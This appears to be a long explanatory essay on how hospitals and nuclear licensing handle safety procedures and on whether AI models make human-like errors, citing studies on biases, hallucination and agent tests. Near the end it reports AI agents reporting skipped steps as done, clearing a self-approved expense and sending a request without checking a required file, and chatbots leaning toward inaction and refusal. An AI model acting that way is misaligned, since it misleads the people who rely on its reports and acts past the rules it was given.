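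If an accident happens once in 100,000 cases, about 82% of hospitals would have no such accident in 20,000 cases, even if their rule against it were useless. The absence of accidents therefore can't show whether a rule works or is pointless.

Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) call the result "safety clutter", meaning procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the actual work safer. They say it builds up when organisations duplicate activities that serve the same purpose, extend precautions from dangerous work to work that doesn't need them, or specify more detail than the job requires. It persists partly because adding a safety measure is easier than removing one. The cancer service where several people each calculated or confirmed the same body surface area is an example of duplication.

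Another objection is that procedures may hold less of an organisation's knowledge than their defenders suppose. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) contrasts two views of safety rules. On one view, experts work out the safe way to do a job and write it down, and departures from it are violations. On the other, rules are always incomplete, and much of the skill is in adapting them to the situation. If the second view is right, some of the most valuable knowledge is in the ways staff depart from the written procedure.

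Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a consultant's blog post, gives an example from intensive care. Nurses sometimes gave a drug without a prescription when a patient needed it urgently and no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, but by the nurses' own standards it was more acceptable if the nurse was experienced, the drug was less potent, or the patient was already receiving it. The researchers proposed software that would let a nurse record the dose and immediately alert a doctor to authorise it. The nurses rejected the idea because they expected managers to ban the practice if the managers learned of it.

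This is one consultant's recollection, and it doesn't establish that the practice was safe. It does show that a model trained on the hospital's written rules would misrepresent how the ward works. Software that enforced those rules could delay urgent treatment or push nurses into a riskier workaround. The organisation kept this knowledge in a habit that staff deliberately left out of the records.

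Given these objections, the organisational-memory argument supports finding out why a step exists before removing it, but it doesn't show that the step is useful. The bigger syringe had a sensible purpose, and patients still died. A step that does work can also become unnecessary. If every hospital had spinal needles that could not connect to ordinary syringes, as the Nottingham inquiry recommended, the case for the minibag would be much weaker. Someone who knew the reason for the bag could recognise when it was no longer needed. Without that knowledge, they would either keep it forever or drop it at the wrong time.

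Sometimes nobody can find the reason for a step. Removing it for a while and watching what happens is a sensible test if the step guards against a common error. The test is poor if the step guards against a rare disaster, because the hospital should expect 20,000 uneventful cases whether or not it needed the step.

### The dispute over nuclear licensing

The nuclear industry is having a similar argument about whether people need to write safety documents themselves, rather than leave them to AI, in order to understand the plant. To build and run a reactor in the US, a company must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant is safe, and the application runs to many volumes of safety analysis. The NRC is separately rewriting its own rules to cut clutter. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports on a 553-page proposal from July 2026, which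 the chairman, Ho Nieh, said would strip out "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool called Gordian, from the company Everstar, had turned a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of an NRC licence application. This took the tool one day, while a team usually takes four to six weeks. The tool also flagged missing information that a real application would need. The department summed up its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate".

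*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives details that make this result more modest. An expert who reviewed the output compared it to a "Revision 0 document", which is a first version. Experts had written both the safety analyses the tool worked from and the instructions it followed at each step. The day covers only the drafting, not the time a team would need to get the draft ready to submit.

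The tool also needed work on distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. A plant normally runs within its operating range and must not pass a safety limit, but both can appear in a document as plain numbers. An engineer who had worked out why the limit was there would be less likely to confuse them, and critics fear losing that kind of understanding.

The most detailed criticism comes from Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute. They argue that documents are a way of making sure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it, not the main aim of licensing. While preparing a safety case, the structured argument that a plant is acceptably safe, engineers identify hazards, compare designs, and explain why the result is safe. If a model writes the text, a company could have the document without the understanding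 it is supposed to demonstrate. They point to a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks the model to describe an image from a plant's licence renewal application, and say that a person qualified to work on the application would not need to ask.

Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that experts would catch a model's errors, because convincing text with small mistakes is hard to review and people tend to trust automated output. Checking it properly could take as much time as the model saves. As evidence, they cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. But that study used tools from early 2025, and their figures on factual accuracy come from models such as GPT-4o, so neither is a reliable indication of how current systems perform. Their argument about the purpose of licensing is less dated, because it would apply even to a tool that made no mistakes. The AI Now Institute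 goes further in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, asking the federal government to prohibit generative AI in permitting.

Developers reply that the tools take over the clerical work and leave the engineering to people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *INL to use Microsoft’s AI to streamline nuclear licensing*, Idaho National Laboratory (INL) says the Microsoft platform it uses does not itself perform analysis. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), INL scientist Jackson Harter says that AI gets his team "between 70 and 90% of the way there", and that the expert must still examine the result and is responsible for it. He adds that faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. If so, engineers could understand the plant better with AI than without it.

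Both sides agree that experts must understand the plant, but they disagree about how much of that understanding comes from writing the application. The amount probably varies from one part of an application to another. The Gordian test mostly involved moving an existing analysis into the NRC's format, which teaches an engineer less than deciding which accidents the plant must withstand. Engineers who write an application themselves may not learn much either, since they can copy an old one without thinking about it.

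There is very little direct evidence. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a March 2025 NASA literature review that found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise safety arguments, and none comparing the costs of different ways to produce those arguments. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a method for evaluating the documents that Microsoft's tool generates, in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. A test of the critics' claim would have to examine the engineers as well as the documents. One team could draft a chapter by hand while another reviewed an AI draft of it. Both teams could then explain the reasons for the chapter's limits and look for errors planted in a third document.

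Similar worries apply to the regulator's own reviewers. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper from the Breakthrough Institute think tank, Stein (2026) accepts that AI could make reviews faster and more consistent, but is concerned that an agency might keep up its output while losing the ability to find errors independently. Written justifications normally protect against this, because a reviewer has to engage with the evidence to write one. A record that merely reproduces a model's reasoning would look like a review but provide little of that protection.

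Stein proposes that a qualified reviewer should form an initial view of findings that matter to safety before seeing the AI's, and that staff should do some reviews without AI on a regular schedule. Stein acknowledges that the evidence comes mostly from medicine, aviation and missile defence, because regulators have only begun to use these tools, and describes the paper's contribution as anticipatory. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) also warns that AI could deskill operators, regulators and researchers, but acknowledges that the effects are not yet well understood.

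### Can AI recover the reasons?

AI might also help organisations keep knowledge when experienced staff leave, which is a pressing need at the NRC. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell says that those who have left are "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows will replace them. The agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, hopes AI will let a newer employee "easily tap into decades of institutional knowledge", according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The commission already has an internal chatbot that answers questions from its own documents. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) describes it as an aid to experts, not a replacement for them.

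Nuclear plant operators have a similar tool. In August 2026, the company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant it developed with three industry bodies, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). One part answers questions from regulations and technical reports, and another, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, deals with operating experience, the industry's term for what plants have learned from past events. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the industry piloted NIVA for six months. A pilot and a list of early users show that people want such a tool, but they don't measure how often it finds the right reason for a rule.

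Finding a reason is harder than finding a document. A consultant at Human Reliability had heard of an AI system that searched incident data for patterns and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents, but the reports merely mentioned equipment with glass parts, which need not have had anything to do with the cause. The story is second-hand, but the error is easy to understand. A language model can also invent a plausible reason that no document supports. Staff should therefore ask for the original incident report or inquiry and read it, because a made-up reason could keep a useless rule in place or make a vital one look obsolete.

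Researchers could test these tools on rules whose origins are known. They might give a system a hospital's incident reports and its current vincristine policy, with the rationale removed, and see whether it connects the minibag to the deaths and explains why bigger syringes failed. They should include some rules with no documented origin, to see whether the system reports that it can't find one.

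Even a system that passed could recover only what someone had recorded. Levitt and March noted in 1988 that computers made retrieval more reliable but could not easily reproduce the casual checking people do when they consult each other. Language models handle ordinary questions far better than the software of that time. But an older colleague asked about a rule may reply that nobody has followed it for years, or that it was written for a machine the plant no longer has. If nobody wrote that down, a model searching the files will present the rule as current.

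## Do models trained on human data make human errors?

Developers train language models on text that contains people's errors as well as their knowledge. An inherited error is one that a model makes because the people who produced its training data made it. If most machine errors were inherited, checks designed for human work would suit machine work fairly well, although an AI checker would also tend to miss what people miss. The evidence suggests that models pick up many of the errors that large numbers of people share, but mostly avoid those caused by limited working memory or fatigue. Some of their biases are stronger than people's and seem to come from a later stage of training.

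### How training copies errors

A language model starts by learning to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word the writer used, whether or not the writer was right. Suppose doctors gave the regular dose of enoxaparin to 8 in every 100 patients who needed a lower one because of poor kidney function. A model that learns from those prescriptions predicts them best by giving the regular dose a probability of 8% for such patients.

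Models that learn from labelled examples copy the labellers' errors. If radiologists tend to overlook a certain kind of hairline fracture, they will label those X-rays "normal", and a model that matches their labels perfectly will do the same. If the labels come from later CT scans instead, they won't contain this error, so the model won't learn it.

A model that has learned how often people make an error doesn't have to make it equally often. A setting called temperature controls how closely the model's choices follow the probabilities it has learned. At a temperature of 1, the model would prescribe the wrong enoxaparin dose 8% of the time, as the doctors did. At lower temperatures, it chooses the most likely answer more often. An answer with probability *p* gets a weight of *p*^(1/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, and the model scales the weights so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 0.2,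 it would make the 8% error about once in 200,000 answers. But if 70% of the doctors had made the error, the model would make it almost 99% of the time at the same setting.

### Why some errors cancel and others survive

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that choosing answers at a low temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among the people whose work the model learned from. This vote sometimes lets the model do better than the best of those people, which it can't do at a temperature of 1 because it then averages them.

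Take a question with two possible answers and 11 independent sources, each with the same chance *p* of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has the probability

Σ C(11, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*), summed from *k* = 6 to *k* = 11.

| Chance that each source is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (people err for their own separate reasons) | 75% | 98% |
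| 30% (a common misconception misleads most people) | 8% | Less than 0.01% |

Adding sources helps when most people are right and does harm when most are wrong. The vote fails so badly in the 30% case because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. If the 70% who were wrong were instead spread evenly over ten different answers, each of those would get only about 7% of the votes and the right answer would come first. Errors are therefore most likely to survive training when many people make the same one.

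Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models on only the moves and results of games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. A weak player may make sensible moves until one blunder loses the game, but different players blunder in different places, so the vote removes many of them.

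The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers think its data were too uniform, because these players' moves varied less in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like one rated 1,500 who makes extra random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. They also point out that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert would.

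In a hospital, a vote of this kind should be better at removing slips than mistakes. If one doctor writes "milligrams" for "micrograms", the slip is outweighed by thousands of correct prescriptions. But a model trained on the hospital's records will learn to ignore kidney function for a certain drug if most of the doctors forget that it matters. Some slips can also survive the vote, because many people may confuse two drugs with similar names.

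### What later training changes

Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to predict its training data. In one common method, the model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as arithmetic or programming problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This can remove a shared misconception, because it rewards the right answer even if most people would get it wrong. The method works only if the model sometimes finds the right answer and someone has a reliable answer key. A hospital's records don't provide one for a disaster as rare as a spinal injection of vincristine.

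In another kind of training, people rate the model's answers, and the model is adjusted to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Schneier and Sanders suggest that developers could use such ratings to make models' errors more human, by penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily. But a rater who shares a misconception will approve of answers that repeat it, and raters' preferences can also introduce biases that were weaker or absent in the original training text.

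Most current models have gone through some mixture of these stages, so researchers can't predict from the mechanism alone which human errors a model will make, and have to compare models with people.

### Reasoning errors in people and models

Larger models often gave more false answers than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3 on classic psychology experiments and found some human biases. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but newer studies still find similar errors.

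Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models questions that each tested one of 11 kinds of everyday knowledge. Each question was a short scene with a blank and two words to choose from. Some questions asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause. For example, a question might say that a bowl of soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but people often choose "warmer".

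People chose correctly 71% of the time, and the models tended to fail on the same kinds of question. Both did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Both were also more accurate about where a city lies after Ali turns around than about where a painting does, although neither moves when he turns. Gemma 4 12B matched people best. Its performance across the kinds of question had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match.

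Studdiford and Lupyan had a second group of 70 people retry the questions they had got wrong, later in the same session. People tended to repeat their errors and would defend them, so the errors weren't simply due to carelessness. In Reason's terms, they are closer to mistakes than to slips.

The 0.89 overstates the resemblance somewhat, because it describes the best-matching model and compares averages. Agreement on individual questions was only moderate. Some scenes are also ambiguous, so some of the counted errors are disagreements with the researchers about which outcome is more likely. The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% right) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched people's answers less closely. One would expect this if training on checkable answers removes errors that models share with people, but these models also differ from the others in size and data.

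LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. They used ARC puzzles, which show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common wrong answer turns the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

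To identify the rule behind a wrong answer, the researchers started with a computer program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model proposed small changes to the program, and the researchers kept a changed version only if running it produced exactly the same wrong answer. This worked for 49% of the human errors they considered and for 51% to 63% of the errors made by two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. (Reasoning models write out long working before they answer.)

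People and models both tended to use a rule simpler than the right one, and both often settled for a rule that fitted only some of the examples. The most common error for both was to use the wrong feature, such as a shape's position when its oddness mattered. This accounted for 45% of the human errors that the researchers could reproduce, and 43% to 64% of the models'.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors, using 56 puzzles on which people and every model had made at least one error. They measured the classifiers by ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random model error as more machine-like than a random human error. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69, so they could tell the errors apart, but not well.

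| Errors compared with people's | Accuracy on the puzzles (people: 59.9%) | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium reasoning effort | 25.0% and 51.0% | 0.68–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort | 72.3% | 0.57–0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 0.58–0.61 |

For the two set-ups that were more accurate than people, the classifiers did not reliably beat guessing. This is compatible with Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that the best models resemble people less, because their study compared which questions people and models got wrong, while the classifiers compared how people and models went wrong on puzzles that both had failed. A strong model may fail on different puzzles from people and still misread a rule the way people do.

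The method is also biased towards finding similarity. It can only describe errors close to the correct rule, so the half it couldn't reproduce may include the strangest ones. The classifiers used fairly coarse descriptions of each error, which could have hidden real differences. The researchers also began by removing human answers that looked like errors of execution rather than understanding, so the study compares mistakes and provides little evidence about slips and lapses. Even so, about 12% of the remaining human errors skipped a single drawing or colouring step, compared with 2% to 9% of the models' errors.

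### Copied errors and coincidences

Neither comparison shows that the models learned their errors from human data. A model and a person can independently give the same wrong answer if an obvious shortcut leads to it.

Both sets of researchers lean towards the shortcut explanation. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models reason largely by matching a scene to familiar patterns. They found units in the models that responded to the particular content of a scene, such as a city or a painting, and others that responded to its abstract structure. Disturbing these units showed that the ones responding to content were mostly responsible for the models' human-like answers. The frequency of word combinations did not explain the resemblance between the models' answers and people's, which is evidence against the simplest kind of copying.

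LeGris and colleagues point to limited effort as a cause. When they cut GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from high to low, the rules behind its errors became simpler. The training data hadn't changed, so the data alone can't explain the difference. People may oversimplify for a similar reason, because finding a complicated rule takes time and attention.

The best way to show that an error is inherited is to change the training data and see whether the error changes. Zhang and colleagues did this with chess players' ratings, and a few studies of bias have done something similar with different stages of training. The remedy depends on whether the model copied the error. Better labels would fix a copied error, but a model that takes shortcuts may need more time to reason or a task that forces it to consider every example.

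### Memory

Forgetting is the human weakness that checklists address most directly, and models are very different from people in this respect. For *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), Wang, Tomlin and colleagues gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tests ranged from repeating a string of digits to answering questions about a map after it had disappeared. People repeated an average of 6.88 digits, while every model repeated 20 without an error. Even the small models were close to perfect on all ten tests.

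This is because a person has to hold the digits in mind, while a language model can refer back to everything in its context, the text it is currently working with. Training on text written by forgetful people doesn't remove that ability.

The researchers wanted models to forget, so that the models could stand in for students in tests of teaching materials. They told the models to imitate people with limited memory, but the resulting errors still didn't look human. When the models got a string of digits wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The models typically changed one or two digits in the middle. People's errors also came in runs more often. After one wrong digit, the next was wrong 71% of the time for people and 56% for the models.

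These figures show that a model trained on a great deal of writing about human memory can still be unable to reproduce its failures. They come from models imitating forgetfulness, so they don't show how models forget when the task calls for accuracy. If similar errors occurred in real work, they could be hard for a human checker to spot, because a ten-digit patient number with one wrong digit looks more plausible than one with a digit missing.

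The tests were also short. Perfect recall of 20 digits doesn't guarantee that a model will use a penicillin allergy on page 40 of a patient's notes. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed to find information in long texts, and Schneier and Sanders mention models that remembered the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. They add that training on more examples of finding information in long texts seems to help. Even a model with perfect memory can fail to use information it has, like the doctor who had access to the drug chart but forgot to check it for an allergy.

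### Biases in decisions

Omission bias is a tendency to prefer doing nothing, even when acting would do more good. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, which set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same bias, including in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

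Most of the models also tended to answer "no" both to a question and to its reverse, a bias that people lacked. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which a roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Such a model answers "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help.

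If the same bias affected checking, a model might answer "no" to both "Is this dose safe?" and "Is this dose wrong?" Cheung and colleagues studied moral advice, so this is only a possibility, but a hospital could easily test it by asking the question both ways and counting the contradictions.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the chatbot version had both biases strongly. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Maier blamed the effort to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. If he is right, these biases come from what people approve of in a chatbot rather than from ordinary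 human writing, even though omission bias is common in people.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its experiment, researchers swapped the models' datasets for finetuning, the later stage of training. The models mostly kept the biases they had acquired while learning to predict text, and finetuning had a much smaller effect on them.

The two results can both be true. The swapping experiment covered many biases and changed the examples of instructions and answers that models learned from. Cheung and colleagues studied two biases in moral advice and compared a raw model with a finished chatbot, which had been through more than one kind of further training. Most biases could come from human text, and a few from making a model cautious and agreeable. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* explains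 that developers can reduce a social bias by balancing a dataset, but cognitive biases are harder to remove because they appear throughout language. It adds that mental shortcuts often serve people well, so a model without them might make worse decisions.

Omission bias, the leaning towards inaction, also varies a lot between models. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull a lever to divert the runaway trolley in the trolley problem. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. When asked about pushing a man off a footbridge instead, GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini said yes 40.1% of the time.

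Small changes in presentation can distort all such comparisons. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about their moral judgements did not hold up. This is less of a problem for Cheung and colleagues, who deliberately reworded the dilemmas and found the biases with several ways of prompting. But all the models they tested are now old, so the size of the biases today is unknown.

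A checker also has to judge how much an error matters, and models don't always judge this as people do. For *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 25 students rated picture descriptions, each with one planted error, on a scale of 0 to 100. When the students could see the picture, they scored descriptions with the wrong clothing colour about 20 points lower than those with the wrong age. GPT-4o scored the two about the same. Both the students and the models treated a wrong gender as serious.

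Sun and colleagues suggest that models absorb social norms about gender from text but lack people's experience of seeing colour. That can't be the whole explanation, because students who saw only text still scored colour errors about 12 points lower than age errors. The study is small and used only a handful of pictures, but it shows that a model trained on human writing doesn't necessarily share people's sense of which errors are serious.

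### Reasoning models in medicine

In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (2024), Wang and Redelmeier tested models on short clinical cases designed to bring out ten cognitive biases and found signs of human-like bias. Developers have since released reasoning models, and one might hope that working through a case step by step would prevent such errors.

*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* bases its conclusion on a comparison of two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, with versions that reason before answering. A newer, broader test gave more encouraging results for the best models. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), researchers examined the written reasoning of 17 models and found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The rate was 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM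 5, but 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The researchers rated 10 of the 93 individual errors as highly severe and none as critical.

The most common errors were search satisficing (stopping the search after finding something), premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon) and anchoring (sticking to a first impression), all familiar to doctors. Invented information was rare. But the researchers classified the errors with a scheme adapted from one for doctors, so the errors were more likely to look human. A model's written reasoning may also leave out part of what produced its answer.

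Other researchers have tried to induce the errors. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted biased suggestions at a vulnerable point while several AI agents worked on a diagnosis. Without interference, the system's first choice was right 50% of the time. A suggestion meant to cause premature closure lowered this to 48%, one meant to cause anchoring made no difference, and another raised it to 52%. The right diagnosis stayed among the top five about as often as before. These effects are small, but they are weak evidence about the strongest models because this system was wrong half the time even without interference.

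Anchoring was the most common cognitive bias in the study of written reasoning, but an anchoring suggestion had no effect here. A model may stick with its first impression but give little weight to someone else's.

*MedEinst* (2026) tests for the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar pattern leads someone to the usual answer even though a detail calls for a different one. Frontier models did well on ordinary cases but were highly susceptible to the effect. In people, strong habits of this kind cause many slips, such as driving towards work on a day off. The models' error is closer to a mistake, because there is no evidence that they had first formed the right plan, but the result could look the same to a patient.

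Reasoning seems to reduce these errors in the best models without eliminating them. A list of information to collect is a standard remedy for people who stop looking too early, and it might help models for the same reason.

### How different are AI mistakes?

Schneier and Sanders claim that AI mistakes are unlike human ones, and the evidence supports some parts of this claim better than others. They expect human errors to cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They think a language model, however, might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

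The newer comparisons contradict the claim about clustering. Studdiford and Lupyan found that models' errors were concentrated in particular kinds of question, often the same ones that people found hard. On LeGris and colleagues' puzzles, the success rates of pairs of model set-ups had correlations of 0.49 to 0.82. The models therefore tended to do badly on the same puzzles, which wouldn't happen if their errors were random.

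But the correlation between people and models was only 0.30 to 0.34. So models' errors do cluster, though often where a person wouldn't expect them, which may be why they seemed random to Schneier and Sanders. The essay's practical warning still holds for an organisation that relies on its staff's sense of which tasks are risky.

The claim that AI mistakes are strange is less well supported, at least for wrong answers to reasoning problems. Many of these answers come from the same oversimplified rules that people use, and weaker models make more of the errors that fit no recognisable category. Schneier and Sanders already allowed for some overlap in January 2025. They noted that rewording a question can change people's answers as well as models', and that models' tendency to guess common names might resemble the human tendency to say whatever comes to mind first.

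Their claim about fatigue is better supported, since a model doesn't get tired between its first case of the day and its thousandth. They also warn that models sound confident when they are wrong. These comparisons of errors did not measure that problem, which matters most when models invent facts or falsely report that they have completed work.

Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, since models don't tire. As with any majority vote, this helps if the model is usually right and its errors are independent. If a misconception makes the model usually wrong, combining its answers makes an error more likely, and their agreement makes the error look more trustworthy. A different model trained on the same human text may share the misconception, which limits its value as a second checker.

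The table sets out how far models inherit each kind of human error.

| Human error | Do models inherit it? | Route | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Often, if many people share them, but less after training on checkable answers | Learning to predict human text or labels, and approval from raters who hold the same misconception | Strong for the mechanism. Moderate for recent models, because similar errors may come from shared shortcuts instead of copying |
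| Biases in decisions | Partly, and some are stronger in models than in people | Human text for many biases, and chatbot training for the leanings towards inaction and "no" | Moderate. Studies disagree about the main route, and many tested models that are now old |
| Memory lapses | Mostly not | None for simple recall, because a model can refer back to its context | Strong for short tests. Weak for overlooking a fact or a step in long work |
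| Fatigue | No | Tired people's errors enter the training data, but scattered ones tend to cancel | Reasoning from how models work, without a direct comparison |
| Slips | Probably few, except slips that many people make in the same way | Scattered slips tend to cancel, while familiar patterns can produce errors that resemble habit slips | Weak. The most detailed comparison removed most human errors of execution before it began |

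## Which machine errors do procedures built for people miss?

Checks designed for people rely on facts about people that the procedures don't state. A pharmacist who is unsure of a dose usually sounds unsure. A new nurse makes most of her errors on work she finds difficult, so a senior colleague can guess what to watch. A tick on a form normally means someone did the step. Two people rarely make the same error on the same day unless something misleads them both.

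These assumptions hold for people often enough that supervisors can plan around them, although there are exceptions, such as pilots who answer a checklist item without looking. Language models can violate all four. They confidently invent facts, fail at an easy step after managing a hard one, report skipped steps as done, and repeat the same error wherever the same model is used.

### Invented facts in a confident voice

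A language model can produce false statements that are as fluent as its true ones, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such errors to two causes. The first is the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. This would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true, because writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Suppose someone mixes true birthdays with an equal number of random false ones and uses the model to sort them, counting a date as true if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 364 (there are 364 wrong dates for each person). Kalai and colleagues prove that

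error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of acceptable answers and |E| the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, the acceptable answers are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and this stage of training pushes it towards zero. A model with no information about someone's birthday can sort answers no better than chance, so its sorting error is about 50% and nearly every answer it writes will be wrong.

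Birthdays are hard for a model to learn because they follow no pattern, so it has to learn them one by one. For facts like these, a model fresh from pretraining should have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Hospitals need many facts of this kind. The usual dose of a common drug appears in thousands of documents, but a particular patient's weight appears in none, and a model that can't find it in the notes can still produce a plausible number.

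The second cause is how tests are scored. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so developers who train models to do well on these tests reward guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

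They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the model that is 30% sure can expect −6 from guessing.

The mathematics is solid, but it applies to models before later training. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a system could look up answers in a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know". They argue that incentives explain why later training hasn't solved the problem, but they did not test this by training models under both scoring schemes and comparing them.

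A model's uncertainty may be measurable even when its wording shows none. Before GPT-4's later training, the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers matched how often it was right, though such training can weaken that match. Repeating a question can also expose a guess, as it did with the three birthdays. But if a procedure shows a pharmacist only a single answer, she sees neither the probabilities nor whether the answer would change.

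Fluent writing can also mislead readers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated several models' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass. The scoring form also changed between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only reason.

### Easy steps after hard ones

A supervisor checking people's work can concentrate on the difficult parts, but this is risky with a language model, which can fail at tasks people find easy. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes spelling harder for it than for a child. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and counts correctly, so letter-counting is no longer a good example of what models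 get wrong.

Newer examples come from office work. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a test by the data company Surge AI, put agents in fictional companies with files, email, chat and a long staff handbook, then gave them routine requests. One handbook required a manager's approval for certain accounting items above $5,000. A $7,500 item had an approval message, but the analyst who had incurred the expense had posted the message himself.

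Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the item, found the message, and looked up five people's profiles to establish who had written it. It then confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the item. The error was in matching a user number to a name, which takes almost no judgement, whereas suspecting that an employee has approved his own expense takes some. A supervisor who saw how thoroughly the agent had investigated would have had little reason to recheck the name.

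In another task, under the handbook's rules, staff were not allowed to ask an insurer to authorise a drug if the patient's laboratory result was more than six months old. The result was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file.

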